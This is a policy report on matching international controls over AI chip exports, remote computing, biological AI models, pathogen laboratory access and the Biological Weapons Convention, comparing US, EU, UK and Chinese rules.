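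In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit for the export or transit of high-performance AI chips of American origin. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Electricity use helps to check the import figures, because a site that has imported thousands of chips but uses little power may not have installed them. The American rule also restricts Chinese companies' use of chips through foreign data centres, which border checks can't detect.

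### Legal sales to China

The United States allows some advanced chips to be sold to China. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced BIS's presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips with case-by-case review. The conditions include customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use, and exporters may ship to China no more than half the volume of the same product sold for use in the United States. Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best, is the most advanced the company may sell there.

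By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a congressional report described in WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. That is about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell. The approved buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips) and Alibaba (75,000), both of which the US Defense Department has identified as having ties to the Chinese military.

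Approved sales do not always lead to deliveries, however. Nvidia described its shipments as limited and said in November 2026 that it had stopped them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nonetheless said he expected no change in the policy.

Even US officials disagree about how strictly to apply the rules. IBTimes Australia's *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reports that Bessent accused the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under US investigation for possibly diverting chips. The BIS (2026) press release on the November rule states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Dozens of governments working from a common list are unlikely to agree when two departments working from the same law differ this much about a suspicious company.

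### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Nobody can count these chips directly, so the researchers extrapolated from press investigations and other partial evidence, which makes the width of the range more informative than the median.

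Court cases make the bottom of the range look plausible. In December 2025 the US Justice Department disclosed a network that it said had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips from one network. Such cases are less useful for judging the top of the range, because smugglers who aren't caught don't appear in court records.

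By May 2026, BIS had approved about six times as many chips for Chinese buyers as were smuggled in 2024, according to the median estimate. The comparison is rough because it mixes years and chip models, and many of the approved chips never shipped. But it suggests that licensing decisions can affect China's supply at least as much as better policing does.

### What makes the two cases different?

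| | Synthesis machines | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The Australia Group agrees a list, and members put it into law | The United States sets its own rules and presses others to follow |
| Who makes the goods | Companies in several countries, including some outside the group | A few chip designers, which depend on a few makers of chipmaking equipment |
| What triggers a licence | Ability to make strands of more than 500 nucleotides | The chip's performance, its destination and where the buyer has its headquarters |
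| Pace of change | Three changes to the entry from 2017 to 2025 | At least six major American rules from October 2022 to November 2026 |
| Aim | Keeping the machines from weapons programmes and terrorists anywhere | Limiting the computing power of China and other embargoed countries |

Chips are easier to control because they have few producers. The United States needed only two other governments to restrict most of the essential chipmaking equipment, whereas no small set of countries can do the same for simple DNA synthesisers. Chip technology also changes quickly, so a performance threshold that covers the best products one year may be out of date soon after. A group that meets once or twice a year and needs every member's consent would struggle to keep up. The drawback of moving faster is that the American rules have changed direction several times, and foreign governments can't easily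 match a rule that may be gone by the time their own law is ready.

The difference in aim matters more for cooperation. Nearly every government has promised not to make biological weapons, and a member of the Australia Group gives up only the sales it finds suspicious. A partner that joins controls against a rival state gives up ordinary commercial sales as well. Such controls make it much harder to invite the rival to join, however important its companies are.

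The chip rules mostly sort buyers by nationality and amount of computing power, which produces an odd result for biosecurity. A Chinese company with a harmless commercial use may need a licence, while a dangerous person in a country with few restrictions can buy a small number of chips without anyone asking why. Under the Australia Group's guidelines, by contrast, officials should consider what the buyer intends to do.

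### Arguments about chip controls

Supporters argue that advanced chips are scarce, difficult to make and useful for military AI, so limiting exports slows a rival even if some chips get through. The applications to sell more than 3.4 million chips to Chinese-tied companies are good evidence of scarcity, because buyers would have had little reason to want so many H200s if Chinese manufacturers could supply enough chips of the same quality. This supports the claim that the controls put China at a disadvantage, but doesn't show how much they have slowed its AI development.

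Critics often object that the controls will undermine their own purpose by pushing China to build its own industry. Chinese experts make this case in *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times that also accuses Washington of stretching the definition of national security. Supporters reply that Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022 and would have continued anyway. They also point to the controls on chipmaking equipment, which are meant to slow the substitution that chip controls encourage. If they are right, the Dutch and Japanese equipment rules matter more in the long run than any American limit on finished chips.

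Some critics would rather let China buy good chips, but not the most advanced ones, so that its companies stay dependent on American technology. This is close to current policy. But an H200 is still useful for the purposes that worry supporters of controls, and the approved buyers include companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military. The policy also puts the Netherlands and Japan in an awkward position, since their companies give up equipment sales while American companies have had permission to sell chips.

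Smuggling is another reason for doubt. The usual answer is that leaky controls still slow a buyer down, because smuggled chips cost more, arrive unpredictably and come without the manufacturer's support. That is reasonable if the true number of smuggled chips is near the bottom of Grunewald and Fist's range, but much less convincing if it is several hundred thousand a year.

Allied governments and companies have complained more about the cost to themselves. Their protests preceded the decision to abandon the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule is narrower, but it still requires companies in friendly countries to investigate who owns their customers, and Commerce has warned that it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Supporters see this as the only way to stop diversion through third countries. Governments may well comply, but those that do so under threat have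 less reason to keep their controls if the threat goes away.

Chip controls also harm biosecurity if they make Beijing less willing to discuss DNA screening, where China's cooperation would help far more than its exclusion. Chip orders reveal too little about what buyers plan to do to show which of them are dangerous. This weakens the argument, which some supporters would make, that the same controls keep powerful AI, including models that could help design pathogens, away from dangerous users.

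## Can checks on remote computing and biological AI models be matched across borders?

An export licence covers a chip that crosses a border, but a customer abroad can use the chip without moving it. In the mid-2020s, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips rented time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as demand in China fell. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export because the seller "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

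The United States has tried to close this gap by having cloud companies identify their customers and by requiring licences for chips that certain customers will use remotely.

### What would a cloud company ask its customers?

In January 2024 BIS proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Its notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), explains that foreign hackers rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move to new ones. A 2021 executive order had called for the checks, and Executive Order 14110, a 2023 order on AI, also called for reports on foreign customers who train large models.

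*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), reproduced in the AGORA database, would require a cloud company to record information about a customer before opening an account, including the customer's name, address, email, telephone number and means of payment, the place where the customer will use the service, and anyone who owns at least 25% of the customer. The company would also have to log the IP address and time of each access, verify the customer's identity with documents or by other means, and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last active. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to run the same checks.

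The minimum list omits the purpose of the work, which is central to customer screening for DNA orders. If the Kenyan researcher in the earlier example rented American chips to redesign her jellyfish protein, the cloud company would learn a lot about her university but nothing about the protein.

Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) explains that a cloud company would have 15 days to file a separate report with the government about a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for cyberattacks. The main definition covered models that were trained on "broad data" and had at least tens of billions of parameters. A model trained only on DNA would not clearly have met this definition, although BIS could add other technical criteria.

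When BIS first asked for comments in 2021, some companies warned of high costs and of losing customers to foreign competitors, and others doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers. BIS responded by offering exemptions to companies with good anti-abuse programmes of their own. The exemptions would reduce costs, but a customer who disliked the checks could still choose a cloud company outside American jurisdiction.

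BIS does not appear to have finished the rule, and AGORA lists it as not enacted. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, removing the basis for the training reports (Federal Register, 2025). A March 2026 notice continuing the underlying emergency still lists the 2021 order (Federal Register, 2026), so BIS could revive the identity checks more easily than the training reports.

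### From identity checks to licences

The American rule of November 2026 regulates remote computing by controlling the supply of chips. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which is equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA.

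Data centres that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across linked sites. The licence requirement also applies if a centre starts serving such a customer after the chips arrive. Centres that already serve one have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies may still use the chips to recommend products and posts.

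Identity checks are also a condition of buying chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' ownership. If the centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. A Malaysian data centre may therefore adopt American checks even if Malaysian law doesn't require them. The checks also extend to some finished products, because the rule covers computing used to train models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

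It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do this. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the main export-control statute covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to that list. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). An earlier version had stalled in the Senate, and the new one was still waiting there in late July. The think tank IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, supports the bill but argues that the Senate's text defines cloud services too narrowly.

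Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that members of Congress were trying in late November to add tighter limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Freshfields had identified that bill as one way to pass the remote-access measure too.

WilmerHale notes that BIS had argued for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. BIS then issued the rule without the Act, and now maintains that its regulations have restricted such rentals since 2023. A data-centre company that relied on the earlier advice has good reason to challenge that claim. A foreign government considering a similar rule would first want to know whether courts will uphold this one.

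### How much computing makes a model worth checking?

Other rules set a training-compute threshold, which imposes duties on developers that use more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train a model. The main advantage is that a developer can estimate this number before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. More computation also tends to produce a more capable model, and it costs so much that a high threshold spares most universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend using compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine, but advise against using it alone to decide which precautions a model needs.

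The 2023 American executive order required developers to report to the government on general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The reports covered training plans, security and the results of safety tests. The order did not forbid anyone from training or publishing a model.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

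Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, falls between the American and European thresholds. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, released it with several partners in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the American order. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, a common rule of thumb for estimating training operations, gives 2.2 × 10²⁴. Its developers reported about 2 × 10²⁴.

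| Rule | Threshold | Evo 2 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order, biological models | 10²³ operations | About 20 times above | Revoked January 2025 |
| US order, general models | 10²⁶ operations | About a fiftieth of the threshold | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²⁵ operations | About a fifth of the threshold | In force |
| US remote-access rule | About 750 H100 chips for restricted customers | Trainable in about 12 weeks at the limit | In force since November 2026 |

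Lowering the European threshold to 10²³ would probably not bring Evo 2 under the systemic-risk duties. A criterion in the Commission's 2025 guidelines is whether a model can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and Evo 2 generates DNA. The AI Act also lacks the separate category for biological models that the American order had.

The new remote-access rule doesn't fill this gap. BIS gives weapons of mass destruction as one reason for the rule, but set the limit with much larger models in mind. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would perform 10²³ operations in about four days, but would need about 13 months to reach 10²⁵. A restricted company could therefore train a large biological model without renting enough chips for the licence requirement to apply.

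### Is compute a useful control point for biology?

Many useful biological models are tiny by the standards of these rules. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, about a thirtieth of the lower American threshold. ProteinMPNN, a widely used protein-design tool, has fewer than two million parameters. A university can train a model of that size on its own machines, where a cloud company's checks don't apply. Neither tool is a weapon, but both show that a model can be very good at a biological task without much computation.

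A government might learn from a check on training that a model exists, but the check can't control who uses the model once its weights are published. Anyone can download Evo 2's weights, for example, and running a finished model takes far less computing than training it. The AI Diffusion Rule included an export control on weights, but BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* limited it to certain "closed-weight" models, which developers had not published. Holland & Knight note that the November 2026 rule removes even that control.

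Any fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If biological models improved at the same rate, a capability that took 10²³ operations in October 2023 would take about 4 × 10²¹ three years later. The rate for biological models could be quite different, but governments would still have to keep revising the threshold, and those that wanted matching rules would have to revise it together.

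Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the largest models deserve attention first. Few organisations train biological models above 10²³ operations, so requiring them to report is a small burden and gives the government some warning. The case for thresholds is stronger for general-purpose models that might help a novice through laboratory work, because the leading ones take enormous amounts of computing and many run only on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control.

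The objections are more convincing for specialised biological models. A compute threshold can identify a few large projects, but it can't be the main safeguard against misuse of small or published models. DNA screening remains the more important check for those models.

### Who may use hazardous data and models?

Controls on data and model access don't depend on a model's size. Under managed access, the holder of a dataset or model lets only users who pass a check use it, often through an online service so that they never receive a copy. The holder can ask what the user plans to do, keep records and withdraw access. Managed access resembles customer screening for DNA orders much more than checks on chips do.

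Some developers already limit what they release. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, published a small version of its protein model ESM3 trained without some viral and toxin data, and offered larger versions through an online service. Filtering is less secure once the weights are public, because users can train the model further. Black and colleagues reported in 2025 that additional training on human viruses restored some of the abilities Evo 2's developers had tried to exclude.

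That makes control of the data more important. In February 2026, researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins proposed "Biosecurity Data Levels" in *Science*. Most biological data would stay open, but access would become stricter for data that could teach a model how to make a virus more dangerous. The proposal mainly covers new data, which is sensible because nobody can recall a sequence that thousands of laboratories have already downloaded.

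Even new data would need coordinated rules. The main public sequence databases in the United States, Europe and Japan exchange their contents daily, so restricting a record in one achieves little if it is public in the other two. Their operators would have to agree on what to withhold and which researchers to trust with it.

Experience with human genetic data suggests the second of these is harder. Researchers in many countries have long applied to the US National Institutes of Health for access to sensitive genetic data, which it restricts to protect patients' privacy. In April 2025 the agency cut off institutions in China, Russia and several other countries, whatever their purpose. National security policy overrode the existing system for checking individual applicants, which remained in place.

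### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Most public information about the terms comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), but an American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American export control on a specific frontier model.

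Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Identity checks like those in the 2024 proposal might have helped it separate customers, but only partly, because they establish who owns an account. This order depended on the nationality of each user, and foreign employees may use an American company's account.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity. It replied that the demonstration had found only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in law.

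Foreign biologists also lost access to the models, although biology was not the reason for the order. Fable 5 already blocked or diverted sensitive biology and chemistry requests, according to the Estonian site am.ee, in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for vetted cyber defenders and research partners. NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026) puts the number of organisations in Anthropic's restricted programme at about 200. The order applied to foreign organisations in the programme even though they had been vetted.

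The British reaction was about dependence on American suppliers. Am.ee reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI and online safety, said the suspension had affected British as well as American customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty. He pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. Britain lost access even though its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Other governments may conclude that they need their own models, which would leave each of them with more rules to match.

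### Do any two jurisdictions match?

No two national governments appear to have matching rules on remote computing or biological AI models. The United States restricts remote access to chips by certain foreign companies, while the EU places duties on providers of large general-purpose models but has no equivalent restriction on renting chips. Neither has a compute threshold in force for biological models or requires managed access to them. The closest match is between two American states, California and New York, which have both passed AI safety laws that use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Those laws are about general models, and the threshold is about 50 times the compute used to train Evo 2, a biological model.

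Singapore and Malaysia have cooperated with Washington on the narrower problem of hardware shipments. Both said they were investigating whether companies had sent servers or chips on from Malaysia in breach of their declarations or the applicable rules, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A Chinese customer who instead rents a chip that stays in Malaysia may not break any Malaysian rule.

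Identity checks would probably be the easiest part to match. Rules against money laundering in the United States and the EU already use a test similar to the 25% ownership test in the 2024 proposal, so cloud companies could borrow banks' methods. Governments would find it much harder to agree on whom to refuse. The American rule depends on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, and a country that trades heavily with China could adopt the same ownership checks without accepting the headquarters test.

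## Do countries agree on who may work with dangerous pathogens?

Countries have no common test for who may work with dangerous pathogens, although governments were restricting access to pathogen laboratories long before anyone rented AI chips. The main American rules are based on a 2002 law that Congress passed after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory who was allowed to work with the bacterium.

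Government rules on laboratory access can cover which facilities may hold a pathogen, which people may handle it and which experiments they may do. If Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, as the FBI concluded, rules on facilities could not have stopped him, but closer checks on staff might have.

| | Facility | People | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal certificate for one site, valid for up to three years | Federal approval of each person after an FBI check | Separate approval for a few kinds of experiment, and further review of federally funded work |
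| United Kingdom | Notice to the government before holding a listed pathogen | Police can demand names, and a minister can bar someone | Notice to the safety regulator, and consent for riskier genetic modification |
| European Union | Notice to the national authority before first use | No common security check | Consent for riskier genetic modification |
| China | Approval or registration, depending on the laboratory's level | The laboratory's director approves entry | Approval from provincial or national officials for highly dangerous pathogens |

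The lists of pathogens differ too. The schedule to Britain's *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* includes the dengue and chikungunya viruses. eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005, still updated) lists neither among the "select agents", the human pathogens and toxins that American law controls most tightly. A British laboratory must therefore tell the government before it keeps dengue virus, while an American one needs no select-agent certificate. Ebola makes a fairer comparison because all four systems treat it as highly dangerous.

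### One virologist, four sets of checks

Suppose a Kenyan virologist wants to test whether a new antibody stops live Ebola virus from infecting cells.

In the United States, she would have to join a laboratory certified to work with Ebola, in the building and for the type of work she plans. She would also need her own approval, which lasts up to three years and depends on an FBI background check with fingerprints. The law automatically excludes some people, including those with serious criminal convictions and most nationals of countries that Washington considers sponsors of terrorism, which do not include Kenya. Because Ebola is in the most tightly controlled tier, her employer must also assess her suitability before she starts and keep monitoring her afterwards. Her antibody test would not need separate approval under the select-agent rules, which require it only for a few kinds of experiment,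 such as some that make a pathogen resistant to drugs.

Britain has no equivalent personal licence. Under the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, the laboratory must notify the government before it keeps the virus. A police inspector can then demand a list of everyone with access. Only people on that list may then have access, and anyone added later normally has to wait 30 days, which gives the police time to object. A minister can bar the virologist by name on national security grounds, though she could appeal to a special commission. Police can also inspect the laboratory's security, and ministers can order it to dispose of the virus if security is poor. Breaking these rules can lead to five years in prison. As a Kenyan, she might also need a certificate under a separate scheme for foreign researchers in sensitive subjects that exempts Americans and EU citizens.

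EU law would do little to check her background. A 2000 directive requires employers to notify the national authority at least 30 days before they first use a dangerous biological agent, but its purpose is to protect workers from infection. Member states add their own security rules, so two countries that follow the same directive can check very different things about her. In Germany she would need a permit that depends on her expertise and reliability, unless she worked under the supervision of someone who had one. In Denmark, a specialised biosecurity agency licenses holders of dangerous material.

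In China, officials would have to approve the experiment itself. China Daily's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), an official English text that predates a 2024 amendment, bars individuals from setting up pathogen laboratories and restricts the most dangerous work to high-level laboratories. Under the National Health Commission's *Administrative Measures for the Approval of Laboratory Activities* (2025), an application for Ebola work of this kind would go to the commission in Beijing, because the work needs a laboratory at biosafety level 4 (BSL-4), the highest of four levels. A provincial authority could approve work on somewhat less dangerous pathogens at level 3. Moving a strain of the virus also requires official approval, according to UNEP's summary of the laboratory regulation.

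China's check on the virologist herself is less centralised. The police supervise the site, but the laboratory's director decides whether she may enter and must refuse anyone who might endanger the laboratory's security. That puts a lot of trust in a director who may want her on the project.

These differences make it hard to call one country's system the strictest. The United States checks people more thoroughly, but China requires official permission for more experiments. Strict rules also don't guarantee good practice. The Jamestown Foundation's *China's New Biosecurity Law Gives Limited Insight into Government Priorities* criticised the Chinese law for giving little detail on how officials would implement or enforce it. The 2025 measures supply some of that detail. Less than a month after the law took effect, the government issued a notice criticising some animal-disease laboratories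 for failing to register or for working illegally with dangerous pathogens, according to Wang's *Biosafety Law*.

The United States has had serious failures too. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax spores that its staff believed were dead. Some went to other countries, including South Korea. Vetting them more carefully would not have helped, because nobody meant to send live spores. Regulators responded in 2017 with rules on how laboratories must prove that they have killed a pathogen.

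If the virologist is approved in the United States, she can ask officials to share that approval with another registered laboratory there. No similar arrangement appears to exist between countries, so each would check her again. Countries would find it difficult to recognize each other's approvals because the quality of a background check depends on the records available. The FBI knows much more about people who have lived in the United States than about someone who has spent her career in Nairobi, and governments don't readily share police or intelligence files.

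### What international texts add

WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) comes closest to a common model for national rules. It proposes that a national regulator keep a list of dangerous material and a register of the institutions that hold such material and relevant equipment, such as DNA synthesisers. A committee at each institution would review projects and report new risks to the regulator, which could update the list.

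It makes sense to combine a list of dangerous microbes with committee review. A list is easy to enforce, but it may not cover an experiment that makes an unlisted microbe dangerous. Committee members can spot such an experiment but may hesitate to stop a colleague's work, so they need a regulator to check on them.

The advisory group that helped write the guidance included specialists from China's disease-control agency and Vector, a Russian state laboratory. An American defence agency helped pay for the guidance. Experts from rival countries can evidently agree on what good oversight looks like, at least when no government has to adopt what they recommend.

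WHO worries that strict regulation could drive projects, jobs and funding to countries with weaker rules. It suggests that countries with lax rules, or none, should not count as qualified to handle the most dangerous material. That would remove the advantage of moving work there, but someone would have to decide which countries are too lax, and WHO has no power to impose that decision.

On 31 May 2024 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member governments meet, endorsed a resolution on laboratory risks. According to IFBA, an international federation of biosafety associations, the resolution calls on governments to include these risks in national plans, train staff and promote a culture of safety and security. It also asks WHO to provide technical help and convene discussions on standards. The draft in WHO's *Extracts from document EB154/2024/REC/1* (2024) expresses concern about gaps in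 countries' laboratory safety and security. But it asks governments to act "in accordance with national context and priorities", which a government could support without changing its laws.

ISO 35001, a standard from 2019, applies to laboratories and similar organisations rather than governments. To meet it, they must identify hazards, assign responsibility, train staff, audit their own work and correct problems. A laboratory can hire an outside auditor to certify that it manages risk systematically, which might reassure a foreign partner. But governments still decide who may handle which pathogen, and a certificate doesn't show that a laboratory's government has vetted its staff.

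The guidance, the resolution and the standard are all non-binding. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, do require governments to report every year on their ability to handle health emergencies, including laboratory safety and security. Governments score themselves, however. Outside experts can carry out a more independent review, called a Joint External Evaluation, but only if the government volunteers. (Treaties against biological weapons add separate duties to secure pathogens.)

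### How many laboratories are there, and who supervises them?

The best public count of BSL-4 laboratories, the *Global BioLabs Report 2023* by researchers at King's College London and George Mason University, found 51 in operation, three under construction and 15 planned, across 27 countries. The researchers relied on public sources, so they could have missed a secret laboratory or counted a planned one that was never built. They also scored each country's published rules, which were generally stronger on preventing accidents than on preventing theft and misuse, and weakest on overseeing research that could be used to cause harm.

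BSL-3 laboratories, which handle dangerous pathogens such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, are much more numerous, and there is no reliable worldwide total. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the number registered under the country's select agent programme had grown from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. No US agency knew how many others there were, because the programme did not require laboratories without select agents to register.

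For the 2021 Global Health Security Index, researchers used public documents to answer the same questions about 195 countries. The index found that 94% had no national oversight of "dual-use" research, which has legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause harm. This is strong evidence that written rules are scarce, but the method doesn't measure what laboratories do in practice. A country may get credit for a law that nobody enforces, or lose points because it publishes little about a system that works. A 2025 resolution text for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region expresses concern that a lack of data makes it harder to design suitable safeguards.

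### Can research grants export a rule?

The American executive order of May 2025 that led to the new DNA-screening policy also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern, and in any other country whose oversight isn't adequate to ensure compliance with American standards. The term covers work that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, with serious consequences for society. The order applies the same restrictions to other life-science research that could threaten public health or security. Grant recipients have to certify that they don't take part in prohibited research abroad, and those who break the rules can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding.

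This works somewhat like a market-access rule, with grants in place of customers. A foreign laboratory doesn't have to obey American law, but it may lose American money if it works in a country with poor oversight. A DNA company can usually meet a buyer's conditions by changing its own procedures, but a laboratory can't create a national regulator, so even an excellent one may lose funding because of its country's poor oversight.

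Supporters of the 2025 order can point to the coronavirus research that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. NIH asked for the institute's laboratory notebooks but didn't receive them, and in 2022 it ended the institute's part of the grant. A funder that can't see what a laboratory is doing has a good reason to stop paying. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longstanding critic of gain-of-function research, welcomed the order.

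Many virologists objected that the order's definition was too vague and could cover useful work on vaccines and treatments. *Nature* reported in July 2025 that NIH had moved to suspend dozens of pathogen studies, some on tuberculosis. These problems were mostly domestic, but vagueness is worse for a foreign government that wants to comply. The order doesn't define "adequate oversight", so a health ministry can't tell which law to pass or how many inspectors to hire.

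Cutting off a grant also ends the funder's right to ask questions. If the laboratory finds other funding, the same research may continue with less outside supervision. Some countries where Ebola and Lassa fever occur have little capacity to regulate laboratories, so a strict reading could stop useful research near the outbreaks.

The White House's July 2026 policy on high-risk research kept the condition about foreign oversight. There is no clear sign yet that any foreign government has tightened its laboratory rules in response. The policy would be more likely to change those rules if Washington published its criteria and helped poorer countries meet them; otherwise, it mainly limits what research Americans pay for.

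### Laboratories that customers never enter

Cloud laboratories, such as the one at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, run experiments for remote customers. A researcher writes instructions on a computer, and robots and technicians carry them out. These laboratories mostly do routine chemistry and biology. A facility that held Ebola would still need permission for the virus, even if its customers worked remotely.

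The rules on people fit remotely controlled laboratories less well. China's law requires approval for staff who enter a high-level laboratory, which a remote customer never does. The British act lets police demand the names of people with access to a dangerous substance, but doesn't mention someone who controls a robot from abroad. American rules define access to include the ability to "carry, use, or manipulate" a select agent. A regulator could argue that this covers a remote customer, but the wording seems meant for people in the building.

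No country appears to have a biosecurity rule requiring cloud laboratories to check their customers when the work doesn't involve listed pathogens. A laboratory may still check them voluntarily, or because sanctions law forbids it to deal with a particular person. In a 2023 memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Shrestha Rath proposed that the US government write screening guidance for automated laboratories, much as it had for DNA companies.

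Cloud laboratories could in principle learn more than a DNA company does, because they see what the customer wants to do with the material as well as what it is. But a customer's procedures are hard to interpret, because mixing, heating and growing cells are part of nearly all biology, and there is no agreed list of worrying procedures like the lists of dangerous sequences. Checking the customer's identity and institution would be an easier place to start.

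A national rule would also leave gaps, because the customer and the laboratory may be in different countries. The Kenyan virologist could send instructions from Nairobi to a laboratory in Pittsburgh that uses DNA from a German company. She wouldn't need an American visa, and she would need an FBI check only if the work involved a select agent.

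## What can the Biological Weapons Convention and the United Nations require?

The three countries in that example, Kenya, the United States and Germany, all belong to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has banned the development, production and possession of biological weapons since 1975. Nearly 190 states are members, including China, which is outside the Australia Group. The few exceptions include Israel, which never signed, and Egypt and Syria, which signed but have not ratified. The convention requires its members to prevent biological weapons, but it doesn't require them to have DNA orders screened.

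Two articles of the Biological Weapons Convention come close to requiring controls on DNA synthesis. Under Article III, a government must not transfer biological weapons, or the agents and equipment for them, to "any recipient whatsoever", or help another state acquire them. Under Article IV, it must take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent such weapons on its territory. Article IV matters more for DNA synthesis because it covers private companies and individuals, whereas Article III is mainly about a government's own conduct.

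Neither article mentions screening, partly because the treaty opened for signature in 1972, when making a single short gene took a team of chemists years and nobody sold genes by post. The drafters also banned purposes instead of listing materials. A laboratory may hold anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon, and the same applies to a piece of DNA. This has kept the ban from going out of date, but it leaves each government to decide which measures are "necessary". A government with a criminal law against biological weapons but no screening rule can say it has met its obligation. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from the INSS at the US National Defense University, similarly complains that the treaty's wording can prohibit a harmful product without prohibiting the work that led to it.

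### What could a review conference add?

About every five years, the parties hold a review conference and try to adopt a final declaration by consensus. The declaration records what the parties agree about each article of the treaty. This lets them clarify a duty without amending the treaty. An amendment would bind only the governments that accepted it.

They did so in 2006, when they agreed that the ban covers artificially created agents and their components, whatever the method of production. This removed any doubt about a virus built from ordered DNA. Export controls are a closer precedent, since Article III doesn't mention them either. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) cites calls by three review conferences for "effective national export controls" to ensure that transfers are only for permitted uses.

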